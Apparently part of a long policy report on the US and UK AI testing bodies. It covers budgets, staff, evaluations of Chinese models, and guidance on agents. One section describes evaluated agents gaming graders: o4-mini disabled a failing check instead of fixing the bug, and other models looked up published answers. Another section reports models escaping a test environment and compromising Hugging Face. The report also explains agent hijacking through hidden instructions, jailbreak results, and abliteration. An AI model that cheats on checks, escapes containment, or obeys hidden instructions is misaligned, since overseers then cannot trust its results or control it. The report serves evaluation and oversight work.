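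In September the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board. According to its announcement, he was a senior technical adviser at the US center and would recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal is sensible, since he could otherwise help the government judge a company he helps oversee, but it means the center can no longer use him for its main work. He could presumably still advise on standards or on research that involves no particular company's model.

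By November even that was uncertain. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview, Patel (2026) introduced Christiano as head of the Alignment Research Center and "previously" head of AI safety at the American institute. He may have left the government, or he may just no longer hold that title. The wording is weak evidence either way, because Patel also called him a former head of the whole institute, a post that Kelly held.

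There is little evidence about the rest of the staff. The Associated Press reported "departures" from the center without saying how many or from which teams. But two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was still testing and researching frontier models as it always had, and NIST's count of more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026 suggests a working team. Those reports came before the departures of Fall and, as far as testing is concerned, Christiano. They show that a group of capable testers was still there 15 months after the layoffs, but they are weaker evidence of its condition at the end of 2026.

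### Three years at $10 million

The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. American fiscal years begin in October, so the three years run from October 2023, a month before Raimondo announced the institute, through September 2026. The Trump administration therefore did not cut the budget when it renamed the institute.

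But the same $10 million has to cover more work. The institute had testing agreements with two developers in August 2024 and with five by May 2026. It had also begun assessing Chinese models. Wages and prices rose too, so the money bought less in the third year than in the first.

If an experienced researcher costs the government $250,000 a year including benefits and office costs, the entire appropriation would pay for 40 of them and leave nothing for computing power. AI companies pay far more than the government can, as Kratsios told a House committee in July 2026, the same week that Fall resigned. He said the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" and needed to attract talented people for "tours of duty".

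On a tour of duty, a person stays for a limited time and then returns to a company or university. If the center worked this way, regular departures would be normal and would not be a sign of decline as long as replacements kept coming. The center would depend even more on a permanent director who recruits steadily, and on candidates who trust that the White House will not remove them in their first week.

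Transformer put the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million. About a third of that came from a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. The center may have to repay some of the loan out of later budgets. Bills before Congress would raise its regular budget, but unless one passes and Congress appropriates the money, the center will return to $10 million a year when the loan runs out.

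### The UK institute's money and people

The British government gave its institute £240 million in 2025, the year it took "safety" out of the name. An opinion article in Mint, which calls the institute the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI models, puts its annual budget at about £66 million. At that rate the £240 million would last just over three and a half years, so it covers several years and isn't directly comparable to the yearly American figure.

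On 24 October 2026, four days before its annual budget, the government announced another £120 million for the institute. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the money as part of a package that also included £100 million for a separate biosecurity laboratory. The institute's £120 million is half the 2025 settlement. AFP did not report how many years the new money covers, so it's too early to say how much it adds to the yearly budget.

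The institute's staff also grew, going "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in about two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. The foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, was describing the experience of its new chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked on the institute's strategy during that time. The two years began around autumn 2024, so much of the growth came after the renaming in February 2025.

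Exact headcounts for both bodies are hard to find. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the UK institute had more than three times the staff of the US center. If the UK institute's "hundreds" of staff meant 200 people, the center would have had fewer than 67, and if it meant 300, fewer than 100. The lower figure is easier to reconcile with a $15 million budget.

The UK institute has also changed directors. In September 2025 the government appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, Transformer reported. The appointment fitted the institute's recent move closer to the security services. By September 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete, who answered Parliament's questions about the missing Anthropic model.

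The larger loss was probably Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. On 23 September, during the dispute over access to American models, the government announced that she would step back from both full-time jobs at the end of the month. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives "personal circumstances" as the reason. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

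Leung had helped set up the institute and build its research program, and her second job gave its findings a direct route to the prime minister. The government promised to appoint a new adviser but did not name a new chief technology officer in the announcement. Goebelbecker left for the foundation in October, so the institute lost two experienced people within weeks. But unlike the American center, it had a director, and Leung kept a formal role.

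### Eight times the budget, or six?

The Associated Press reported that the US center gets about one-eighth as much funding as the UK institute, while Transformer wrote that the institute has "almost six times" the center's funding. The estimates differ mainly because Transformer counted the loan and the Associated Press did not.

The comparison is easy to reproduce. At about $1.33 to the pound, the British budget of £66 million is roughly $88 million.

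| What counts as the US budget | US center, per year | UK institute, per year | UK budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation only | $10 million | $88 million | 8.8 |
| Appropriation plus half of the loan | $15 million | $88 million | 5.9 |

The second row matches Transformer's figure. The first is closer to nine than eight, so the Associated Press may have rounded down or used a smaller British figure. For example, £60 million a year would give a multiple of almost exactly eight.

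Transformer's number better describes what the center could spend in 2026. The Associated Press's number better indicates its funding after the loan, since only the appropriation is regular funding. Neither includes the £120 million that Britain announced in October. If the government spread that sum over three years, the institute would have £106 million a year in total, or about 14 times the American appropriation.

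The UK institute has almost six times the funds and more than three times the staff, which gives it up to about twice as much money per employee. Higher pay could explain some of the difference, and spending on computing power and grants to outside researchers could explain more of it.

The ratios overstate the difference between the two governments' testing, however, because the center borrows experts whom other agencies pay, as it did for the o1 tests and now does through the TRAINS Taskforce. The British institute gets similar help from the National Cyber Security Centre, but the American security agencies are much larger. But borrowed experts have other jobs, and the center can use them only if their employers are willing to lend them.

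## What did the US center find when it tested Chinese models?

Between September 2025 and July 2026 the US center published five evaluations of Chinese models, the last jointly with the UK institute. The Chinese models trailed the best American ones throughout, by a wide margin in hacking and software engineering and by much less in science and mathematics. In the first evaluation, the center also found that three models from the company DeepSeek were far easier to turn against their users than American models were.

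The center needed no agreement with the developers for most of this work because the models are open-weight. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training, so anyone can download and run them.

### How the center tested DeepSeek

The DeepSeek evaluation came out on 30 September 2025, ten weeks after the White House told the center in the AI Action Plan to study Chinese frontier models. According to NIST's official summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It ran them on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Some were public, and the center had built others with universities and federal agencies. Thirteen of the 19 measured performance.

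GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 are closed models, available only through the developer or a cloud provider, while gpt-oss is open-weight. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that the center ran the DeepSeek models from their weights rather than through the company's online service. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and DeepSeek's own app could behave differently, for example if the company adds filters.

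The center also compared the cost of completing tasks, which is more useful than comparing list prices because a model that writes more text or needs more attempts can cost more in total. DeepSeek had the lower list prices, but GPT-5-mini matched or beat V3.1 for about 35 percent less on average over the 13 performance benchmarks, counting retries and calls to software tools. GPT-5-mini was a reasonable choice for this comparison, since a buyer wants the cheapest model that can do the job. But the result is of little use to a company that runs the free weights on its own computers and pays for hardware rather than for each request.

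### Where the DeepSeek models lagged

In December 2025 the center, then still CAISI, published scores on eight of the performance benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, solved on each, alongside the best American score and gpt-oss's score.

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V3.1 | Best US model | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 36.7 | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 42.2 |
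| Cybench | Hacking | 40.0 | 73.5 (GPT-5) | 49.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 54.8 | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 42.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.0 | 90.2 (Opus 4) | 85.5 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in several languages | 82.2 | 87.7 (GPT-5) | 77.7 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 79.3 | 86.9 (GPT-5) | 71.2 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 86.2 | 91.8 (GPT-5) | 82.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 77.6 | 91.9 (GPT-5) | 72.9 |

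NIST wrote that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" in software engineering and hacking, the two areas with the largest gap. That is about right for software engineering, where Opus 4 solved 22 percent more tasks than V3.1. But in hacking the best American model solved more than 80 percent more, so NIST's summary understated the center's strongest result. The security news site iHLS reported the higher figure, "up to 80%".

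The gap was much smaller on science and math questions, where FDD (2025), a brief from a Washington research institute that favors a hard line on China, noted that DeepSeek performed nearly at parity. That slightly overstates DeepSeek's performance on OTIS-AIME, where it trailed by 14 points, but the benchmark has only 30 problems, so the gap is about four problems.

The last column shows an exception to the official finding that DeepSeek lagged behind "U.S. models". V3.1 outscored gpt-oss, the only American model tested that people could also download, on six of the eight benchmarks and trailed it only in hacking. It also beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests. DeepSeek clearly lagged behind the best closed American model in each subject, but someone who wanted an open-weight model for programming or science had a good reason to choose DeepSeek.

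### Hijacking and harmful requests

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in data an AI agent will read, such as an email, website or code repository, to make the agent act against its user. NIST's examples of the harm are stealing the user's data and running malicious code.

To test for this, researchers build a simulated workplace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. They give the agent an ordinary job, such as summarizing the day's mail, hide an attacker's instructions in one of the items, and count the share of scenarios in which the agent carries them out. The choice of attack matters a great deal, because a weak one makes every model look safe. In the center's later tests, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes in detail, staff used practice scenarios to pick the most effective attack against each model, then measured its success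 on different scenarios. An attacker would also practice first, and scoring on new scenarios keeps an attack that succeeded by luck in practice from inflating the rate.

In the DeepSeek evaluation, agents running on R1-0528, the company's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those on American frontier models to follow the malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials, all in simulation. Ticong gives the rates for one test, in which the attacker wanted the user's two-factor login codes. R1 tried to send them out in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the American models.

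The center also sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of them and the American models with 8 percent. NIST's summary does not give the number of requests, but the difference is too large to be due to chance at any plausible sample size.

Still, the jailbreaking and hijacking results have different consequences for an open-weight model. Someone who wants harmful answers can download the model and remove its refusals, for instance by abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress them. Resistance to jailbreaks therefore only delays a determined person. But when an attacker hijacks a user's agent, the user is the victim and has good reason to keep the model's defenses in place. The hijacking result is therefore more useful to businesses thinking of building on DeepSeek.

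The jailbreak comparison may also reflect how companies deliver their models. In its 2026 safeguard tests, the center ran closed American models with the filters that ordinary customers get, and ran Chinese models without added filters, as people who host them would. This fairly represents what users of each face. But if the center did the same in 2025, part of the difference between 94 and 8 percent comes from filters around the American models rather than the models themselves.

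### Party narratives and downloads

When the center asked politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. According to Ticong, V3.1 repeated them in 12 percent of its Chinese answers and 5 percent of its English ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. The fourfold difference therefore fits the Chinese answers better, since V3.1's rate in English was about twice the American rate.

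Outside researchers had already seen the same tendency. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) compared R1-0528 with the original R1 and found that the newer model gave more "template" answers, which often read like official statements and evade the question. The center's count of misleading narratives may understate censorship, because a model that declines to discuss a subject repeats none of them.

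The center measured adoption by counting downloads. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, and downloads of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models had risen 135 percent, according to a news story that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted. Growth from a low starting point produces large percentages, and people may download a model without using it.

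Later figures from the center make DeepSeek's rise look less one-sided. In December it reported that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had 10 percent as many first-month downloads as R1 and less than 5 percent as many as gpt-oss. That means gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1. But V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. According to Ticong, that was about 25 percent more than the American open-weight model in the comparison received in its first month.

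### "Adversary AI"

Secretary Lutnick introduced the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said American AI "dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed the phrase "adversary AI" to the report. In NIST's announcement, the phrase is Lutnick's, though the center's official task list also includes the term "adversary AI systems".

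The center's researchers were more careful than the secretary. They described their findings as preliminary and limited to the subjects they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. "Far behind" is accurate for hacking but not for general knowledge, where V3.1 was one point behind the leading model. The hijacking results support a warning about the three DeepSeek models but not about foreign AI in general, since the center had tested only one foreign company's models.

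Politicians used the report within days. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, who hoped it would win more support from both parties for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Divyansh Kaushik of the consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies called the Chinese models "like Huawei on steroids", referring to the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. But the obvious worry about DeepSeek on a government phone is that the app sends what officials type to servers in China. The center ran the models on its own systems, so it did not test for that.

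The fiercest objection came from Eric Hartford, a developer who makes open-weight models that do not refuse requests. Hartford (2025), in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He complained that it:

- contained no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data, yet spoke of national security risks;
- relied on private benchmarks that nobody else could check;
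- left out other open-weight models, such as Llama and Mistral, which he thought would show the same weaknesses;
- gave no method for its claim about costs;
- did not test American models for American bias.

He is right about the backdoors. NIST did not report finding any, and a model that runs on its owner's computer with no network connection sends nothing to China. But NIST's main security claims were about hijacking and jailbreaks, and those claims could be true even if DeepSeek planted nothing. A company that connects an easily hijacked agent to its email is at risk from any attacker who can send it a message. His point about bias is also fair, but it is more about how much the test covered than whether its findings were true.

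Hartford's complaint that the center had not compared DeepSeek with other open models is half right. One of the four American models in the comparison, gpt-oss, is open, and Hartford himself called it "hilariously easy to jailbreak", though he gave no figures. But with only one other open-weight model in the set, the center could not show how much of the weakness was peculiar to DeepSeek and how much was common to open-weight models. Including Llama and Mistral would have made the comparison better.

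Hartford wrote that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token" (a token is a word or piece of a word), but the center's claim was about the total cost of a task, which can be higher even when each token is cheaper. The center does not seem to have replied to him publicly, but several of its later reports dealt with the questions he raised.

### Four later evaluations

| Model | Developer | Published | Main comparison |
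|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 12 December 2025 | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 in hacking and software engineering |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 17 July 2026 | Level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 23 July 2026 | Far below the best American models in hacking |

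Kimi K2 Thinking matched or beat V3.1 on all eight benchmarks and beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1 percent to 91.8 percent. The center called it the most capable Chinese model at its release. The center also repeated its test of Party narratives with more questions, so the scores are not comparable with those from September. When asked in Chinese, the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points, compared with 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

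The biggest change in method came with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

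p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The center fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then put the models' abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. The center calculated the eight-month lag by finding the American model with roughly V4's ability, GPT-5, and counting back to its release.

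The eight-month lag is a better summary than a count of benchmarks won, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability at everything. V4 fits that assumption poorly. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but solved an estimated 32 percent of a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 46 percent for Opus. The lag is therefore an average over subjects where V4 was roughly level and subjects where it was further behind, and weighting them differently would change it.

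The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared the center's chart with an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, in which the gap between the two countries has held fairly steady. Both can be right, because a constant eight-month Chinese lag becomes a larger gap in points if the leading American models improve faster than before.

The V4 report also gave a good answer to the charge about private benchmarks. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. It did much worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent, against 60 for Opus 4.6 and 78 for GPT-5.5. Hidden tests are useful because developers publish their best results and a model's training data may have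 included public test questions. The center had also fixed its benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose the ones that made a Chinese model look bad. Outsiders still cannot check PortBench, although the center promised a full description.

To compare costs, the center excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then compared the cost of running the two models on tasks that both had solved. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. As the center said in a heading, the cost advantage had mostly passed to DeepSeek since 2025.

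### What GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 added

The GLM-5.2 assessment is the most thorough of the five. CAISI (2026) announced it on 17 July, after the reported halt to public capability reports in June. The center judged the model as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Those are lags of about six months overall and four months in hacking. The overall lag may not show that China had been catching up since May, because the results table no longer includes abstract reasoning, where V4 had trailed badly.

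Staff tried to test GLM-5.2 fairly. They ran the compressed version that Z.ai seems to offer customers and reproduced two of the company's results to rule out mistakes in the setup. They also used its recommended prompt for mathematics, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. Their results still did not support Z.ai's claim that the model's coding ability was between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent.

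The security results for GLM-5.2 help settle what Hartford and the center had left open, by showing that weak resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks is not an unavoidable property of open-weight or Chinese models. The center tried 31 public hijacking attacks with four malicious tasks, hiding the attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. None hijacked the model. When software kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American ones. Without added filters, it also refused most of 30 overtly malicious hacking requests, even when staff used the best of 30 public jailbreaks.

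But the center acknowledged that such resistance is worth less in open-weight models, because people who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards. The refusals also depended on how a request looked. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on a browser component, since nothing in them indicated a criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

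Six days later the center and the UK institute published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot AI had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, so this time the results were out before anyone could download the model.

The testers asked Kimi K3 to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. It scored 32 percent of the available points, more than GLM-5.2's 24 percent. Two weeks earlier, the center had given GLM-5.2 21 percent on the same benchmark, and it did not explain the change. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

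In a second test, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven of ten. Both institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if somebody gave it a way in. They added that the simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route to the end. The American models ran without their outer filters, as is common in capability tests.

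None of the four later reports repeats Lutnick's language about dominance and adversaries, and the center credited Chinese models where they did well. The test of Party narratives, which the Action Plan had requested, has not appeared in the published evaluations since December 2025. After the center was renamed in autumn 2026, NIST still showed GLM-5.2 in the news section of the center's page, and no evaluation of a Chinese model later than Kimi K3 seems to have come out.

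## What other technical work continued at the US center?

Besides testing models, the US center continued to write voluntary guidance, research test methods, and work with AI institutes in other countries after it was renamed in June 2025. Its research on agents that cheat in tests and its guidance on agents that exceed their instructions are safety work, though not labeled as such. Its standards for agents and its help for federal buyers mostly serve to speed up AI adoption, though parts of them would also make agents safer. The old institute's main guidance on preventing misuse has stalled.

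### Guidance documents

The stalled guidance, NIST AI 800-1, covers managing the misuse of "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could be used for harmful as well as useful purposes. The old institute published a first draft in 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second draft until 15 March. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, recorded the end of the consultation but no final version, and NIST still listed only drafts in mid-2026. No official seems to have withdrawn the guidance or explained the delay.

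| Document | Subject | Published | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Managing the risk of misuse | January 2025 | Second draft |
| AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmark tests | January 2026 | First draft |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark results | Early 2026 | Report |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems already in use | Early 2026 | Report |
| Joint guidance with NSA and CISA | Handling control incidents | October 2026 | Version 1.0 |
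| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | November 2026 | First draft |

Most of the newer documents are about how to measure AI systems rather than how to make them safe. AI 800-2 covers benchmarks that software can run and grade without human help. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it explains how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyze and report the results. The center drew on its experience of testing frontier models with American developers, so some of what it learned in private is now public. NIST acknowledged that such tests cannot meet every objective, but recommended them to organizations short of time, expertise or resources.

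Researchers at Princeton University responded with *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which presents their findings on the reliability of agents. An average score can hide how often an agent fails. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of its attempts will succeed ten times in a row only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), which is hardly reliable enough for a hospital or bank.

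AI 800-3 deals with a subtler problem, which is that a benchmark score can be exact for the benchmark's own questions but uncertain for similar ones. Suppose a model solves 30 of a benchmark's 40 puzzles and gets the same ones right every time. Its score on those puzzles is exactly 75 percent, but its success rate on other puzzles of the same kind is uncertain by about 7 percentage points in either direction. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* presents the report as joint work by the center and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The report recommends generalized linear mixed models, which are closely related to the item response theory that the center applied to DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. This method treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool, so it can estimate how an AI model would do on questions outside the benchmark. The center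 and the laboratory tried it on 22 frontier models and three popular benchmarks.

None of this is safety research in a narrow sense, since the same statistics would work for a test of an ordinary skill such as French grammar. But tests for dangerous abilities need them too, and small samples were a problem in the early joint reports with the UK institute.

The newest draft is closer to the old institute's concerns. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced it on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027. Uplift studies are the most direct way to find out whether a model would help a novice do something dangerous, though they can also measure how much a model helps with ordinary work such as accounting.

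### Agents that cheat or exceed their instructions

In December 2025 Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman published the center's research on agents that cheat on tests. NIST defines cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. Staff used an AI tool to search transcripts of the center's past tests, then checked every successful case by hand.

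They found two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination", the agent finds the answer somewhere it should not have looked. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, for instance, searched the internet for published solutions to hacking puzzles. In "grader gaming", the agent satisfies the scoring software without doing the task. GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a particular software flaw, but instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a check in a program fail, but disabled the check instead.

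Models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3 percent of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and in about the same share on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On CVE-Bench, which asks models to attack known software flaws, they did so in at least 4.8 percent. These are minimums because the tool may have missed cases. CAISI found that models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. Every model in the Cybench analysis tried to guess the answer to at least one puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right.

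Anthropic's Opus 4 was one of the models that cheated successfully on CVE-Bench. Its 30-point lead over DeepSeek V3.1 on that benchmark was among the center's strongest results against DeepSeek. The average cheating rate of 4.8 percent is too low to explain the lead, although the rate for a single strong model may be higher.

The center treats cheating as a measurement problem. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* does not try to determine whether a model understood that it was breaking the rules, and calls models' willingness to violate the spirit of their instructions "a separate and important issue". That is sensible if the goal is accurate scores, but an agent that disables a check instead of fixing a bug is a textbook case of misalignment. The center's transcripts record what agents did when nobody had asked them to cheat. With more work, such as giving every model the same tasks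 and the same number of attempts, the transcripts could become a test of models' propensity to cheat.

CAISI returned to the method in a later post, *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. It says its research blog also covers competitions in which people try to break the defenses of AI systems.

The clearest work on loss of control is the October 2026 guidance on control incidents from NIST, NSA and CISA. That July, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Its definition of a control incident excludes misuse and hijacking, so it covers roughly misalignment. The agencies also define a near-miss as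 an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

The three agencies advise developers to watch for channels through which agents could copy model weights. Researchers on loss of control have long worried about this kind of escape, although the document never uses the phrase "loss of control". MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans a group within its AI Consortium on monitoring and containing agents, so the October document is probably not the last.

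### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

The center launched this program on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives its aims as wide adoption of agents, secure operation on behalf of their users, and smooth cooperation between systems, "while cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its three parts:

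- **Industry standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines, and it works with other agencies to keep the United States in the lead in international standards bodies.
- **Open protocols.** Protocols are shared rules that let agents and services from different companies work together. NIST looks for obstacles to them, and the National Science Foundation funds the security of open-source projects.
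- **Research.** NIST studies how to establish which agent is acting and for whom, and develops security tests whose results can help people compare products.

The center asked the public to submit information on agent security by 9 March. The Information Technology Laboratory sought comments by 2 April on a separate paper about agents' identity and permissions. The center also planned to hold listening sessions, starting in April, on what keeps particular industries from adopting AI.

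The most substantial result so far came from a different part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. On 27 October it published ten principles for managing agents' identities, after receiving more than 600 responses to the paper on identity and permissions. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that, under the principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and permissions that are minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw. For example, an agent that pays a company's bills might get permission to pay one supplier for one day, need a person's approval for large sums, and leave a record that it cannot alter.

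These principles are meant for ordinary business security, but they would also help against misalignment. A payment limit enforced outside the model works whether an attacker has hijacked the agent or the agent has gone wrong on its own. NIST's staff wrote that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and admitted that current technology does not fully meet every principle.

The center does not seem to have published any guideline based on the answers to its own request for information. The October guidance on control incidents covers some of the same topics, but it came from the AI Action Plan's instructions on incident response. Participants in a May workshop on incident response raised related problems, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They warned that isolating one computer may not stop an agent with access to many connected services, and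 that an incident may be hard to reproduce because a model can respond differently each time.

### DualChem

The center signed its research agreement with Scale AI in February 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. Scale published the first resulting benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. According to FedScoop, the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with. Experts compiled DualChem's 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. The questions are realistic and leave the asker's purpose unclear, whereas older benchmarks mostly use openly harmful requests.

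Scale's tests of about 30 models showed that models often recognized a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said this surprised her most. Answering is not necessarily a fault, because the questions have legitimate uses and a model that refused all of them would be useless to chemists. But the models also did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, as researchers would expect them to. Training models to act on their own warnings would not be enough to fix this, because their ratings of how serious a question was also differed considerably from the experts'.

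A model that complies with a request may still not be useful. The best models got about 67 percent of the questions right. If a novice needed five correct answers and could not check any of them, a model with that accuracy would get all five right less than one time in seven (0.67⁵), assuming independent errors. This calculation is crude, since real users can ask again or look things up.

DualChem is safety work, and it continued after the center was renamed. In 2026 the center signed a similar research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology.

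### The international network

Commerce Secretary Raimondo announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes during the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and the US government hosted its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Around the end of 2025, the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. AISI welcomed the change as a sign of "a shared commitment to rigorous, evidence‑driven approaches". The network published a list of key practices and open questions in early 2026, and AISI reported in July that the members had met in Seoul to continue the work.

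The network's July guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) leaves out the hardest subjects, which are how to build tests, how to interpret results, attacks on safeguards, and tests of agents. For agents, it refers readers to other sources, including the US center's AI 800-2, so the center still has influence abroad. The guidance gives countries without large testing teams a common procedure, but it leaves each government to decide what a result means, which is where governments are most likely to disagree.

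The US center's closest foreign partner is still the UK institute. UK AISI and CAISI have tested agents together since 2024, and in July 2026 they jointly tested the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 test is better evidence of a working partnership than membership of a network, because the two teams had to agree on tasks, methods and conclusions within days of the model's release.

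### Federal buyers and NIST's other programs

In March 2026 the center agreed to help the General Services Administration, the agency that handles much of the federal government's purchasing, evaluate AI products. The work supports USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out and compare AI tools. According to *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026), the center will provide ways to measure security, reliability and performance on an agency's own tasks, guidelines for assessments before deployment, and tools for checking systems already in use.

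In the General Services Administration agreement, unlike the center's agreements with developers, "before deployment" means before a government office starts using a product, which may have been on the market for months. The tests may protect the office from an unreliable or insecure product, but they are unlikely to uncover a new danger before the model's release, so the agreement does little to continue the old institute's testing.

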